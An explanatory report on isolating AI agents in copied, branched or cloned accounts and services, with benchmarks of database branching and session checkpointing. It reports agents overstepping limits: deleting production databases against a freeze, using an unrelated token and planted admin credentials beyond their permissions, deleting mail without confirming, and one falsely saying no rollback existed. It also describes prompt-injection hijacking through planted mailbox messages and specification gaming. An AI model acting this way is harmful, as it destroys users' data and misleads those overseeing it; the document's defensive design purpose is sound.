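# Giving AI agents copies or synthetic versions of accounts instead of the real ones

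## What it means to give an agent a stand-in for a real account

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending mail, editing files, changing database records or making payments, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. The obvious place for an agent to work is the live account, meaning the real mailbox, database, file store or service account, where every change takes effect at once. The alternative is a stand-in, which is any environment the agent gets in place of the live account, whether copied, cut down or invented. The owner can then inspect what the agent did and either apply the good changes to the live account later or discard the stand-in.

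### Agents, tools and write access

Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, includes a system only if it works with little oversight, pursues broad goals through several steps, changes its surroundings and copes with vague instructions. The practical test is whether the system can make at least three tool calls on its own and has write access to a computer.

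In a tool call, the model generates text that requests an action, such as running a database command. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates the next request. The harness also holds the agent's memory, its permissions and any points at which a human must approve an action, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes. Two agents built on the same model can therefore differ greatly in what they can access and do.

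The harness needs a credential to act on an account. This is usually a token, a long string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. The service can check whether the token permits a deletion, but not whether the deletion is a good idea.

Suppose a freelancer asks an agent to tidy a mailbox of 12,000 messages, correct some of their 800 contacts, move a few meetings, send three replies and pay one invoice. Each of these tasks involves changing the account, so a mistake would change the account too. If the agent only had to read everything and summarize it, a mistake would produce a bad summary, which the freelancer could ignore.

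*Agentic Data Environments*, a position paper from Columbia University (Ang, Huang et al., 2026), makes the same point with taxes. An agent that reads financial records to estimate last quarter's revenue can return a wrong number, but one that also corrects the accounts, overwrites earlier filings and submits the official return can cause a penalty or a lawsuit, because each of these steps changes a record and has immediate consequences.

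### Two deleted databases and a mailbox

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application on Replit, a platform where users describe a program and an agent writes it. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. After nine days of work, the agent ran some queries that came back empty, then issued commands that deleted the live production database. By SaaStr's account, the database contained 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that no rollback was possible, but SaaStr got its data back.

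The instructions failed, and nothing else protected the live data because development and the live application shared one database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Replit has since separated the two databases and barred the agent from modifying the production one. The agent can still read live data through a replica, a read-only copy that the platform keeps up to date. Changes that the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes. First, Replit flags the changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy of production for testing and waits for the user's approval.

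The second case suggests that a separate environment is not enough on its own. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which was already a stand-in. When a credential did not match, the agent searched for another and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database and the backups stored beside it. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories and emails.

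In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company later recovered the data from backups it kept elsewhere. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, but Abdelwahab lists several narrower types and concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS had a token on disk that could do far more than its purpose required. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and Railway has since applied the same delay to deletions made through its programming interface.

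When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its action. Still, this one is consistent with the real fault, which was that staging and production looked separate even though a single token gave access to both.

A smaller loss the same year was closer to the freelancer's situation. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence group, tried the personal agent OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, then gave it access to her real one and told it to confirm before acting. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the agent started deleting mail without asking, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. *Holding Agents Accountable with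 Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites Yue's explanation that the agent had summarised its own conversation history and lost her instruction in the process. The toy inbox was too small to reveal this problem.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compare the Replit and PocketOS deletions with a third at DataTalks.Club, where a coding agent worked from an outdated configuration file and destroyed a database and its automatic snapshots. They observe that in all three cases the agent's instructions did not stop it, and the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach.

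They also ran experiments in which a simple agent, driven by one of six small open-weight models, worked through tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems, for 9,468 trials in all. Under default settings, the share of trials with permanent loss of protected data ranged from zero on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The choice of model mattered about as much, with rates from 3.0% to 16.8%. These models are much weaker than the ones companies deploy, and in more than half of the cases of loss, the only data lost was a backup copy of one table, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to other settings. The Cassandra result does show the value of automatic snapshots, since agents made destructive mistakes there too and the snapshots made every one of those losses reversible.

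### Why the environment has to bound the loss

Ang and colleagues make a general argument from cases like these. They express the value of automation as benefits minus costs. They point out that benefits build up gradually over many successful tasks, while costs come abruptly, can be very large and are hard to reverse. If an agent saves the freelancer half an hour a week, it saves 26 hours in a year, and one purge of client correspondence could wipe out that gain in an afternoon.

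They then argue that greater average reliability will not win people over as long as a catastrophe remains possible. They base this on prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. This claim seems too strong, since people board aeroplanes even though they could crash, and companies kept connecting agents to production databases after July 2025.

A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend. The expected damage from an agent is the chance of a failure multiplied by the size of the loss, and a better model mostly reduces the chance. Limiting the size requires a safeguard that still works after the model has failed. An instruction in the prompt can't do this because it depends on the model to follow it. The paper therefore concludes that the environment must limit the loss through isolation, the ability to roll back changes, and enforced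 rules about where data may go. DAPLab, the laboratory behind the paper, adds that today's databases and services are designed for human users, who act slowly and with some judgement about context.

### Four kinds of stand-in and two ways to use them

Programmers have used stand-ins for decades. A staging environment is a near-copy of a live system where a team tries out a new release before customers see it. A sandbox is a space where a program can run without affecting the rest of the machine. The word also covers test versions of payment services, which accept fake cards and move no money. People who use these tools know they are testing, and they normally discard the data the tests produce. An agent, however, may be doing real work in the stand-in, which may contain someone's real letters.

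Stand-ins come in four kinds. A full copy contains all 12,000 messages, all 800 contacts and the whole calendar as they stood at nine this morning. A snapshot is that frozen state, and a branch is a writable version that starts from the snapshot and then changes separately from the original. Making a branch doesn't have to involve duplicating every byte, since copy-on-write lets it share whatever has not changed. A reduced copy leaves out or disguises the data that the task does not need. For example, an agent that corrects phone numbers does not need the freelancer's letters from her doctor.

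Synthetic data goes further and replaces the records with invented ones that resemble them, so the agent sees made-up clients writing about made-up projects. This protects privacy well, but tidying the invented mailbox does nothing for the real one, because no real message corresponds to an invented one. The last kind, the behavioural clone, is software that imitates an outside service's interface and responses. The freelancer can't copy her bank as she can her mail, but she could use a clone of its payment interface, which would accept the agent's request, return a believable receipt and transfer no money. Most practical set-ups will mix the kinds, for instance a reduced copy of the mailbox and a clone of the bank.

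Fidelity, or how closely the contents and behaviour match those of the live account, matters for all of them. A stand-in can be faithful in most respects and still miss one that matters. Yue's toy inbox, for example, presumably resembled a real inbox in everything except the amount of mail.

The same stand-in can serve two purposes. One is as a working copy, whose changes are meant for the live account. The agent sorts the copied mailbox, the freelancer reviews the result, and her software applies the changes she accepts to the real one. This checking and applying is called reconciliation. It gets harder if the live account has changed in the meantime. If the agent corrects a client's address in the copy while the freelancer enters a different correction on her phone, somebody has to resolve the conflict.

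With a rehearsal copy, the user discards the agent's changes and keeps only the lessons. The freelancer might learn that the agent confuses two clients with the same surname, and reword her instructions. But the agent then has to do the job again on the live account, and the rehearsal protects her only to the extent that the agent behaves the same way there.

Neither use covers the whole afternoon's work. The three replies and the invoice are outside effects, meaning actions that reach other people or systems. The moved meetings are too in practice, since a calendar service normally notifies everyone invited. A reply sent inside a copy reaches nobody, and nothing done to the copy can recall a reply that was really sent. Some outside effects have a compensating action, a later step that reverses or offsets the earlier one, as a refund does for a payment, but an indiscreet email has almost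 none. So only the work on the mailbox and the contacts fits wholly inside a stand-in, and the other three jobs need some further arrangement.

### Three dangers

How much a stand-in helps depends on why the agent does harm. The simplest case is an honest mistake, where the agent misreads a request, guesses wrongly or loses an instruction, and neither it nor anyone else is working against the user. As far as the accounts show, the Replit, PocketOS and OpenClaw incidents were all mistakes of this kind. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events. Of these, 92 were failures without an adversary, and 87 of those did real harm. Another 110 were attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, and 92 of those did real harm. Because the registry includes only what people chose to disclose, it can't give failure rates, but it does show that mistakes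 are a substantial part of the known harm. This is easy to forget when a test suite such as InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, all triggered by an attacker.

A stand-in works best against mistakes. If the agent wipes the copied mailbox, the freelancer makes a new copy. But a less obvious error, such as one wrong phone number among a few hundred right ones, still reaches the live account if she approves the whole batch without reading it.

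Hijacking, by contrast, involves an attacker. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "agent hijacking" for attacks in which someone places malicious instructions in data an agent is likely to read, causing it to take harmful actions its user never intended. A mailbox is an easy target because anyone can send messages to it. One of the 12,000 messages might contain a notice that a supplier's bank details have changed, or an instruction to forward last year's contracts to a new address.

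A full copy contains that message too, so the agent is just as open to hijacking inside the copy. The copy keeps the damage away from the real records, and the freelancer may notice a changed account number on the invoice at reconciliation. But it doesn't keep information secret, because an agent with any outside connection can leak copied contracts as easily as the originals. Ang and colleagues therefore separate state safety (protection against unwanted changes) from data safety (control over where information flows), and they assign branching only to state safety. A reduced copy does help with data safety, because the agent cannot leak information it was not given.

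Narrow permissions don't fully replace a stand-in account. Kaya and colleagues restricted their agents to ordinary editing of records, as the database vendors recommend. On four of the systems, this barely reduced the loss of original data. Between a third and a little over half of that loss came from agents carrying out deletions requested in a planted instruction, which their permissions allowed.

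The remaining danger is an agent that pursues its own aims without any attacker or misunderstanding. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists this separately from adversarial attacks. According to the request, an uncompromised model may still threaten security if it games its specification, satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, or if it otherwise pursues misaligned objectives. A stand-in immediately limits what such an agent can do, but it is less dependable here than against mistakes. The agent might look for a way out of the copy, or make a harmful change there that a hasty reviewer would miss.

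An agent may not need a sophisticated method to get from a stand-in to the live account. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's credential in an ordinary application table. Agents with restricted permissions read it and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, and one model, Qwen3.5-9B, did so in 20 of the 70 trials in which it came across the credential. In most cases the agents were trying to finish a change that their own permissions did not allow, so this is no evidence of hostile aims. But an agent with hostile aims would use the same method, and the PocketOS agent used it while trying to fix a staging problem. A stand-in therefore must not contain working credentials for the live account, although its owner may want to plant fake ones, known as honeytokens, that raise an alarm when anything uses them. An agent that has come to expect copies may also mistake a live account for one and treat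 it with as little care.

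## How a full copy is made cheaply

A freelancer's mail, contacts and files might take up 50 gigabytes. Duplicating all of it each time an agent sorts a few folders would be slow, and a handful of attempts would fill the disk. Copy-on-write avoids this by duplicating only what changes. It works for files, databases and, with the most difficulty, running programs.

### Files

AgentFS, a file system for agents from the database company Turso, is a simple example. It is an overlay file system, which presents two layers of storage as one folder. The base layer is the original folder. The delta layer starts empty and stores everything the agent changes.

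According to Turso, AgentFS looks for a file in the delta layer first and goes to the base layer only if it finds nothing there. When the agent first writes to a file, AgentFS copies that file into the delta layer and changes the copy, which later reads find first. When the agent deletes a file, AgentFS puts a marker called a whiteout in the delta layer, which hides the file from the agent. None of these operations writes to the base layer, so the original files stay the same. The owner can discard the agent's work by deleting the delta layer.

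In Turso's example, a 10-gigabyte project with one megabyte of changes needs only about one extra megabyte of storage. That is true if the changed files are small, because AgentFS copies a whole file even when the agent changes one line of it. In *Chronos*, Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues (2026) changed 4 kilobytes in each of sixteen 128-megabyte files. AgentFS and OverlayFS, the overlay system built into Linux, both copied every file in full. The group's own file system copies only the 4-kilobyte blocks that change, and it was over 4,000 times faster than OverlayFS and 10,000 times faster than AgentFS on this step. The difference could matter for a mailbox, since some mail programs keep a whole folder of messages in a single file.

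The overlay keeps the agent's changes out of the original, but if the freelancer edits a file that the agent has not yet changed, her edit can show through into the agent's copy. The Chronos file system therefore requires the source folder to stay read-only for as long as any copy depends on it, which is difficult if she still needs to work in it. File systems such as Btrfs and ZFS avoid the problem by taking a snapshot first, after which the original and the copy can change independently.

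Copies of copies are also slower to read, because each one adds a layer and a read may have to search all of them. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) found that one such read on OverlayFS took about 1.3 milliseconds with no extra layers and 5.7 milliseconds with 50. The delay hardly matters for a single file, but it adds up for a program that opens thousands.

### Database branches

A database can share records in much the same way. A branch is then a pointer to storage it shares with the original, so creating one copies no records. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cloned a 100-gigabyte test table in 0.20 seconds, using 314 kilobytes of extra space. Inserting the same rows into a new table took 115 seconds and 34 gigabytes.

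Designs differ in what the pointer refers to, as Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) explain in *BranchBench*. In Neon, a hosted version of the PostgreSQL database, the pointer refers to a position in the write-ahead log, the running record of changes that a database keeps for recovery. Two branches share the log up to that position, then each adds its own entries. Creating a branch copies nothing, but reading from it may require Neon to replay log entries to reconstruct the data.

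In Dolt, the pointer refers to the root of a tree in which every node's name is a hash, a short fingerprint of the node's contents. Changing a record creates new nodes only along the path from that record up to the root, and the old and new trees share all the other nodes. This makes it easy to find the differences between two branches and merge them, but every read has to start at the root and go down the tree.

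Xata and TigerData copy data at the level of storage blocks, underneath the database. The database software needs no changes, but each branch needs a new database server, which takes time to start. PostgreSQL 18 can also clone a database through the file system, but only if nobody else is connected to the original, so this method is poorly suited to a live account in constant use.

Chronos adds branching to existing databases by attaching a range of numbers to each record. A branch can read a record if the branch's reading point falls within that range. Suppose the main branch has the numbers 1 to 99 and a reading point of 1, and a client's address is tagged 1–99. Creating a branch for the agent gives the new branch the numbers 1 to 39 and a reading point of 2, and moves the main branch's reading point to 40. Both 2 and 40 fall within 1–99, so both branches can read the same address without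 Chronos copying any data.

If the agent then changes the address, Chronos tags the new version 2–39 and leaves the old one visible at 1 and at 40–99, so the agent reads the new address while the freelancer still reads the old one. To delete the address, Chronos puts a marker over 2–39, which works like a whiteout. Checking a range is quick however many branches exist, but the numbers eventually run out. With 32-bit numbers, a chain of branches can be only 14 deep, while 1,024-bit numbers allow 448.

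*Zeta-Lite* (2026), a small database that runs inside a web browser, uses a simpler version of this idea. It keeps a log of record versions and represents each branch as a timestamp marking where the branch split from the log.

### BranchBench

Most of these products were designed for developers, who might create one branch to test a change. An agent could create far more. In Monte Carlo tree search, for example, the agent tries an action, scores the result, and returns to the most promising states to try further actions, so each state needs its own branch.

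BranchBench tests whether databases can handle this. At each step, a worker picks an existing branch, creates a child from it and connects to the child. It then changes the data or the table structure, runs queries to evaluate the result, and in some workloads deletes the branch. Ang and colleagues defined five workloads and gave each system two hours per workload. The table lists the number of steps completed by Neon and DoltgreSQL, the PostgreSQL-compatible version of Dolt.

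| Workload | What the agent does | Steps | Neon | DoltgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Adds a column, fills it in and tests the result | 100 | 25 | All |
| Failure reproduction | Replays past changes to find the one that caused an error | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning | Tries different repairs for missing or odd values | 200 | 26 | All |
| Tree search | Assigns orders to warehouses and extends the best plans | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
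| Simulation | Plays out 1,000 random futures side by side | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

The other systems did worse overall. TigerData completed only failure reproduction. Xata completed nothing, partly because the company disabled the researchers' access during the experiments. The researchers also tried two methods built into PostgreSQL, its cloning feature and ordinary transactions, which can undo uncommitted changes. Both completed failure reproduction and simulation, where the agent deletes each branch right after evaluating it, but neither could run the other three.

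Neither Neon nor DoltgreSQL finished the tree search in the experiments DAPLab ran in March 2026. Neon gives every branch its own computing resources, which makes queries fast, but it completed only 3% of the search because its hosted service stopped at 20 active branches. DAPLab notes that Neon documents this as a soft limit. DoltgreSQL created branches without problems, but its queries were slow and it ran out of time after completing 17% of the search.

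The paper's best-known figure is that reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower on systems built for fast branching. It comes from comparing DoltgreSQL with Neon, mainly on queries that read many records. The abstract's description of a slowdown "as branches deepen" is easy to misread, because neither system's reads slowed down when the researchers used a single branch and only increased the number of other branches. DoltgreSQL was faster than Neon at looking up single records, and Neon took up to 25 times longer to create a branch and up to 1,500 times longer to switch to one.

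In a shorter workshop paper on the same benchmark, Ang, Weldon and colleagues (2026) caution that the set-ups were not equivalent. Neon ran as a hosted service and DoltgreSQL on a server that the researchers controlled, so Neon's times include network delays. These delays could explain part of Neon's slow branching but not DoltgreSQL's slow reads, since Neon's read times included them too.

The storage comparison is weaker. On software development, Neon used 4.0 gigabytes and DoltgreSQL 93 megabytes, a 43-fold difference, although Neon had completed only a quarter of the steps. Neon probably used more because adding and filling a column rewrites data that the branches had shared. But Neon reports its storage use with a delay, and the researchers treat the figures as rough orders of magnitude. DoltgreSQL used more storage than Neon on failure reproduction and data cleaning, in the first case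 because it keeps the history of deleted branches.

The freelancer needs one branch for an afternoon and can wait a few seconds for it, so these limits wouldn't affect her much. They matter for agents that search through hundreds of alternatives.

### Newer databases

Two systems from September 2026 have improved on these results. Zhou and colleagues report that Chronos completed all five workloads under the same two-hour limit and ran the tree search six times faster than DoltgreSQL. Its record-keeping made ordinary database and search operations 1.12 to 1.75 times slower than on the same systems without branching. Every query has to pass through Chronos, so a program that connects directly to the database would bypass the isolation.

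The comparison also makes the original findings less bleak, because ordinary software could already do the job, though slowly. A plain PostgreSQL set-up, with a separate database for each branch on top of Btrfs snapshots, also completed all five workloads, but it was nearly 17 times slower than Chronos on the tree search.

Gou and colleagues tested Git4Data on a much larger database of about 47 million rows. It ran four of the workloads 8 to 18 times faster than DoltDB, the MySQL-compatible version of Dolt. These runs used five agents taking 20 steps each, so the tree search was a tenth as long as the original. The simulation did use 1,000 agents at once. Git4Data finished it in 400 seconds, but DoltDB did not finish in two hours. In both papers, the people who built one of the systems ran the tests. Even so, BranchBench's conclusion that no system can run these workloads is out of date.

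### Why copying one part is not enough

An agent's work rarely stays inside one database. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang et al.) describes an agent working in Python with an open database connection. The agent has loaded data, installed packages and looked up which tables and columns exist, and is about to try a different table structure.

If the agent branches only the database, the Python process still has the old structure in memory and may try to use a column that no longer exists. If it branches only the Python process, both copies of the process are still connected to the same database, and changes from one experiment affect the other. If that database is the live one, the agent would be modifying the live account while apparently working in a copy.

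A coherent copy therefore has to include everything the session depends on, such as open files, cached data, changed tables and variables set in the terminal. Copying too little leaves the parts inconsistent, and copying the entire machine every time takes a lot of computing resources. The paper proposes using a component's own branching where it has any and having the operating system copy the rest.

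Undoing work raises the same problem. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that some popular coding agents return to an earlier state by resetting their files with Git, the standard version-control tool. Programs that are still running then have file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. To recover the true earlier state, the agent would have to start again and repeat every action.

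### Copying a whole session

Containers, which package a program together with the files it needs, are the usual way to isolate a coding agent. Saving a container preserves edited files and installed packages but loses running programs and the state of the terminal. It is also slow, because container tools prepare the result for use on other machines. Ang and colleagues needed 11.21 seconds to save a 2-gigabyte container. Their own tool, Checkpoint-lite, saved only the file system in 66 milliseconds, and the time it takes does not depend on the file system's size.

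Running programs are harder to save. CRIU, a Linux tool, freezes them and writes their memory to disk, so saving takes longer when they use more memory. With one gigabyte of memory and files, Checkpoint-lite took 1.46 seconds and a container with CRIU took 8.84 seconds. Checkpoint-lite was about six times as fast in that test, compared with about 170 times for files alone.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, so a snapshot of one can include nearly everything, including the operating system, but that is a lot of state to save and restart. Dong and colleagues measured 1.07 seconds to save a snapshot and 0.42 seconds to restore one on E2B, a service that runs agents in small virtual machines. An agent that does this after every action will spend much of its time waiting.

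DAPLab has released two tools for this problem. StateFork is an interface that lets the same agent run on containers, CRIU, virtual machines or other systems. The commands to build an environment, run something in it, save it and restore it are the same on each. Waypoint, which appears to be the released form of Checkpoint-lite, is one of these systems. Waypoint saves files, running programs and the terminal session, including the current directory and any background jobs.

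The terminal mattered more than the developers had expected. They gave an agent tasks from TerminalBench, a set of command-line problems, and compared tree search on different systems with running the agent 20 times and keeping the best attempt. The 20 attempts solved under 30% of the tasks in more than two hours. Tree search with Docker, which saves only files, did about as well. A container with CRIU saved more but did worse, because it was slower and the missing terminal state confused the agent. With Waypoint, the search matched the 20 attempts in under ten minutes and then exceeded them. DAPLab was testing its own product and gives few details, but the CRIU result suggests that saving more of a session does not always help if something important is still missing.

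DeltaBox speeds up saving by taking advantage of how little changes between steps. In a set of software-repair tasks, an average step changed 12% of the memory in use and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox freezes the current file layer and a duplicate of the running process at the same moment, and both share unchanged data with later versions. Dong and colleagues report that saving takes 11 milliseconds and restoring takes 2. Saving doesn't delay the agent because it happens while the language model is generating its next action. However, the frozen duplicates accumulate, and without limits memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves. *Planarian* (2026) similarly pairs a CRIU checkpoint with a ZFS snapshot of the files.

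TClone copies an entire desktop, with its open windows, browser tabs and clipboard. It briefly pauses the original, records how its programs relate to one another, and rebuilds them in a separate container that shares the original's memory. The original then continues while TClone writes a permanent version to disk. Huang and colleagues found that TClone was up to 4.9 times faster than cloning a virtual machine and up to 3.4 times faster than CRIU. Whole tasks finished at most 1.9 times faster than with virtual machine cloning and 1.5 times faster than with CRIU, since much of the remaining time goes to the language model.

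TClone closes connections to outside servers when it makes a copy, because a server can't treat two copies as the same client. Each copy has to connect again, which it can do because a copied desktop includes the browser's cookies and saved passwords. A more faithful copy is therefore more likely to contain working credentials for the live accounts. To limit this risk, Huang and colleagues record which files and system functions a person uses in each application and restrict the agent's copy to those. They concede that agents also run scripts that people don't, and that tasks such as installing software need separate rules.

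DeltaBox and TClone both require changing the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and many users can't or shouldn't do that. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative from NVIDIA that needs no special permissions and runs on Linux, recent Macs and Windows. It relies on gVisor, an ordinary program that imitates the kernel, so all of the session's state is inside one program, which can copy it directly.

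In a test with chip-design software, TimeTravelContainer cut the time to clone a session from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 and reduced memory use by 31–72%. The slow method saved the design to disk and loaded it again, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the system would perform against DeltaBox or TClone. TimeTravelContainer is still the most plausible of these systems for the freelancer's own laptop, although nobody has reported testing it with a mailbox and a browser.

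### The cost of keeping copies

Once creating a copy takes a second or less, most of the expense is keeping it running. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) added up the costs of running agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Processors and memory for the agents' environments made up 16% of the total with GPT-6 Sol, 34% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. This share is likely to rise, because the price of a given level of model ability has fallen steeply while server prices have stayed about the same.

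Much of that money pays for idle resources. An environment needs its processors in short bursts, but it normally occupies its memory the whole time, including while the model generates its next action. TideSand moves idle memory to disk and brings it back just before the agent needs it. Together with more careful scheduling, this let the same machines complete 3.8 to 10 times as much work as they did with resources reserved for each agent.

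Storage costs also grow with time. A new branch takes up almost no space because it shares nearly everything with the original. But as the live account changes, the system has to keep the old version of each changed record for as long as the branch needs it. Neon must retain old log entries for this reason, and Git4Data can't clear out data that a named snapshot still uses. The freelancer's copy will take up very little space if she deletes it the same evening, but more every week if she forgets about it.

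## Imitating services that cannot be copied

Taking a snapshot requires access to the storage or the machine underneath an account, and only the provider has that access for Gmail, Slack or a bank. The freelancer can download her messages, but not the software that filters spam, checks permissions and delivers her replies. Her Slack workspace also includes other people's accounts, which aren't hers to copy. Even a perfect copy of her bank records could not make or receive payments.

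People who build and test agents have the same problem. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortage of tests on everyday applications to private data, laborious set-up and services that only work with a personal account. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is dangerous to let a half-trained agent log in, and that some websites restrict bots.

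When a service cannot be copied, developers can build an imitation that answers requests as the service would. The imitation can play back recorded replies, run new code written to behave like the service, or use a language model to generate each reply. Most imitations copy the service's API, the set of requests that other programs can send to it, though some also copy the screens that people use.

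### Playing back recordings

Software companies have imitated services with recordings for years. A tool saves the requests that a program sends to a service, along with the replies. When a new request arrives, the tool returns the reply to the closest recorded request. According to *From Network Traces to System Responses* (2015), CA Technologies was already selling a product that did this even for services whose message format it could not parse.

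A recording can't supply an answer that the service never gave. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a payment service that declines charges above $100. The recordings contained no declined payments, so playback approved a charge of $100.01. Across 110 test scenarios on 14 services, playback returned the right values in at most 1% of them.

The test behind that figure was harsher than it looks. Zhang chose many scenarios because they were missing from the recordings, and for two of the three systems the recordings had no reply text. But a more advanced method, which adapts the closest recorded reply to the new request, still scored only 7% when Zhang gave it real replies to work from.

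*Firefly* (2026) handles the gaps more cautiously. Its simulator looks up similar recorded calls, and a language model answers from them or returns an error if none is equivalent to the new call. In its evaluation, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent matched real ones byte for byte. This approach would suit lookups such as exchange rates better than a mailbox, because a plain recording of an inbox still lists a message after the agent has deleted it.

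### StrongDM's clones

A behavioural clone avoids this problem because it is a working program with its own database. The best-known examples are in StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, which has clones of Okta (which manages logins), the task tracker Jira, Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. StrongDM needed them because it sells software that manages access permissions across services like these, and coding agents write and test that software without any human reading the code.

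Simon Willison, a programmer who saw a demonstration in October 2025, describes how StrongDM's team made its clones in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026). As he understood it, the team gave a coding agent a service's full public API documentation and had it write an imitation as a single self-contained program with a simplified user interface. Jay Taylor, who created the clones, added that the goal was for popular client libraries, the ready-made packages developers use to connect to a service, to work with each clone exactly as they do with the original. StrongDM then compares each clone with the live service until it stops finding differences in behaviour.

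The clones let StrongDM run thousands of test scenarios an hour without paying for API calls, hitting request limits or triggering abuse detection. StrongDM can also simulate failures that would be dangerous on a live service. Willison's screenshot shows a stream of simulated Okta users introducing themselves in the imitation Slack, each about to need access to different systems.

McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's technology chief, argues in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that faithfully cloning a major service was always possible but wasn't worth the money until coding agents became good enough. That seems broadly right, since three people had clones of half a dozen services working within three months, whereas the older commercial products mostly replayed traffic. The cost of the clones is still unclear, because McCarthy's suggested spending on AI models, at least $1,000 a day per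 engineer, covers everything the team does. Willison doubts that the approach is attractive at that price.

The bigger problem is the lack of evidence that the clones behave like the real services. StrongDM gives no figure for how much of each API its clones cover or how often their replies match the real ones, and Willison describes the Slack clone as covering "a subset of Slack". Checking that a clone works with a client library is useful, but it mainly tests whether replies have the expected form. An Okta clone could pass and still grant access that the real Okta would refuse. The rule of stopping when no more differences turn up also depends on how thoroughly someone looks for them.

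Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of AI writes StrongDM's software and judges whether it works, so the writer and the judge can miss the same fault. It adds that no human built the replicas either. The objection is weaker for the replicas than for the rest of the system, because they can be checked against the live service without relying on any model's judgement, although somebody still has to think of the right tests.

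Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, were blunter. In the thread *Building Attractor*, one complained that StrongDM had nothing to show, and another argued that someone who knows the system still has to check that it does what its designers intended. A team member replied that they were sharing methods, not selling anything. A third commenter read the code of CXDB, a database that StrongDM had released, and found places where it silently ignored errors. CXDB is not one of the clones, so this is only weak evidence about them, but a clone with the same fault could report success after failing to save a change.

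Wang and colleagues report how often an imitation agrees with the real service, a figure StrongDM does not give. They imitated Lark, a workplace suite with chat and calendars, and compared the results with 50 real calls, of which Lark had accepted 25 and refused 25. An imitation based on documentation alone agreed with Lark on 58% of the calls. It rejected 13 of the calls Lark had accepted, often because it imposed restrictions that Lark does not have, and accepted 8 of the calls Lark had refused.

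Their better version agreed on 94%. To build it, they first made valid calls to the real service from test accounts. A language model then altered these calls to provoke errors, for example by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory settings. They then turned the recorded successes and failures into Python code that stores changes and reproduces Lark's error messages. Fifty calls is a small sample, but the large gap suggests that documentation leaves out much of what a clone needs. StrongDM's comparisons with live services may therefore matter more than its first drafts based on documentation.

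### Letting a language model answer

Each service takes work to clone. A language model can instead read a description of a tool and make up a reply to each request. ToolEmu (2023), by Ruan and colleagues, introduced this approach as a way to find risky behaviour in agents without connecting them to real tools. According to Zhang, ToolEmu checked only whether the replies were plausible, not whether a real service would have given them.

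That may be enough to find out whether an agent would ever send a confidential file to a stranger, but not for a rehearsal, where the freelancer wants to know what will happen in her own account.

Zhang's system, MIRAGE, also has a language model answer each request. Zhang compared the model's answers with those of the real services. The model got the values right in 93% of scenarios when it could read a service's source code, and in 18% when it couldn't. The 18% figure is the relevant one for Gmail or a bank, because the freelancer will never see their code.

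Using more capable models helped little. Two of them together fixed only 11 of the 90 scenarios that the first model had failed when it didn't have the code. Adding one example reply for each type of request, with the changeable values removed, raised the success rate from 18% to 40%. Collecting real replies therefore seems more useful than switching to a better model, although 40% is still poor. MIRAGE also takes 1.5 to 3 seconds to answer a request, while a recording takes less than a thousandth of a second.

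Other studies report much higher figures, mainly because they measure something easier. In *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), a language model judged 96.0% of 26,716 simulated replies valid. The judge compared the replies with the API's specification and the earlier calls, not with a real service, and the sample came only from runs in which the agent succeeded. For replies that had to reflect a change the agent had made earlier, the share fell to 88.7%.

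*Gecko* (2026) tests whether replies from simulated tools are good enough to show if a task succeeded. A language model acting as judge was only slightly less accurate with simulated tools, recognising 91.3% of successful runs compared with 96.7% with real tools. In both cases, it correctly identified 87.5% of failed runs and mistook the rest for successes.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), concludes that researchers have well-established ways to check whether an environment is correct but have studied fidelity much less. The figures above are consistent with this, since hardly any two of them measure the same thing.

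### From the clone to the live service

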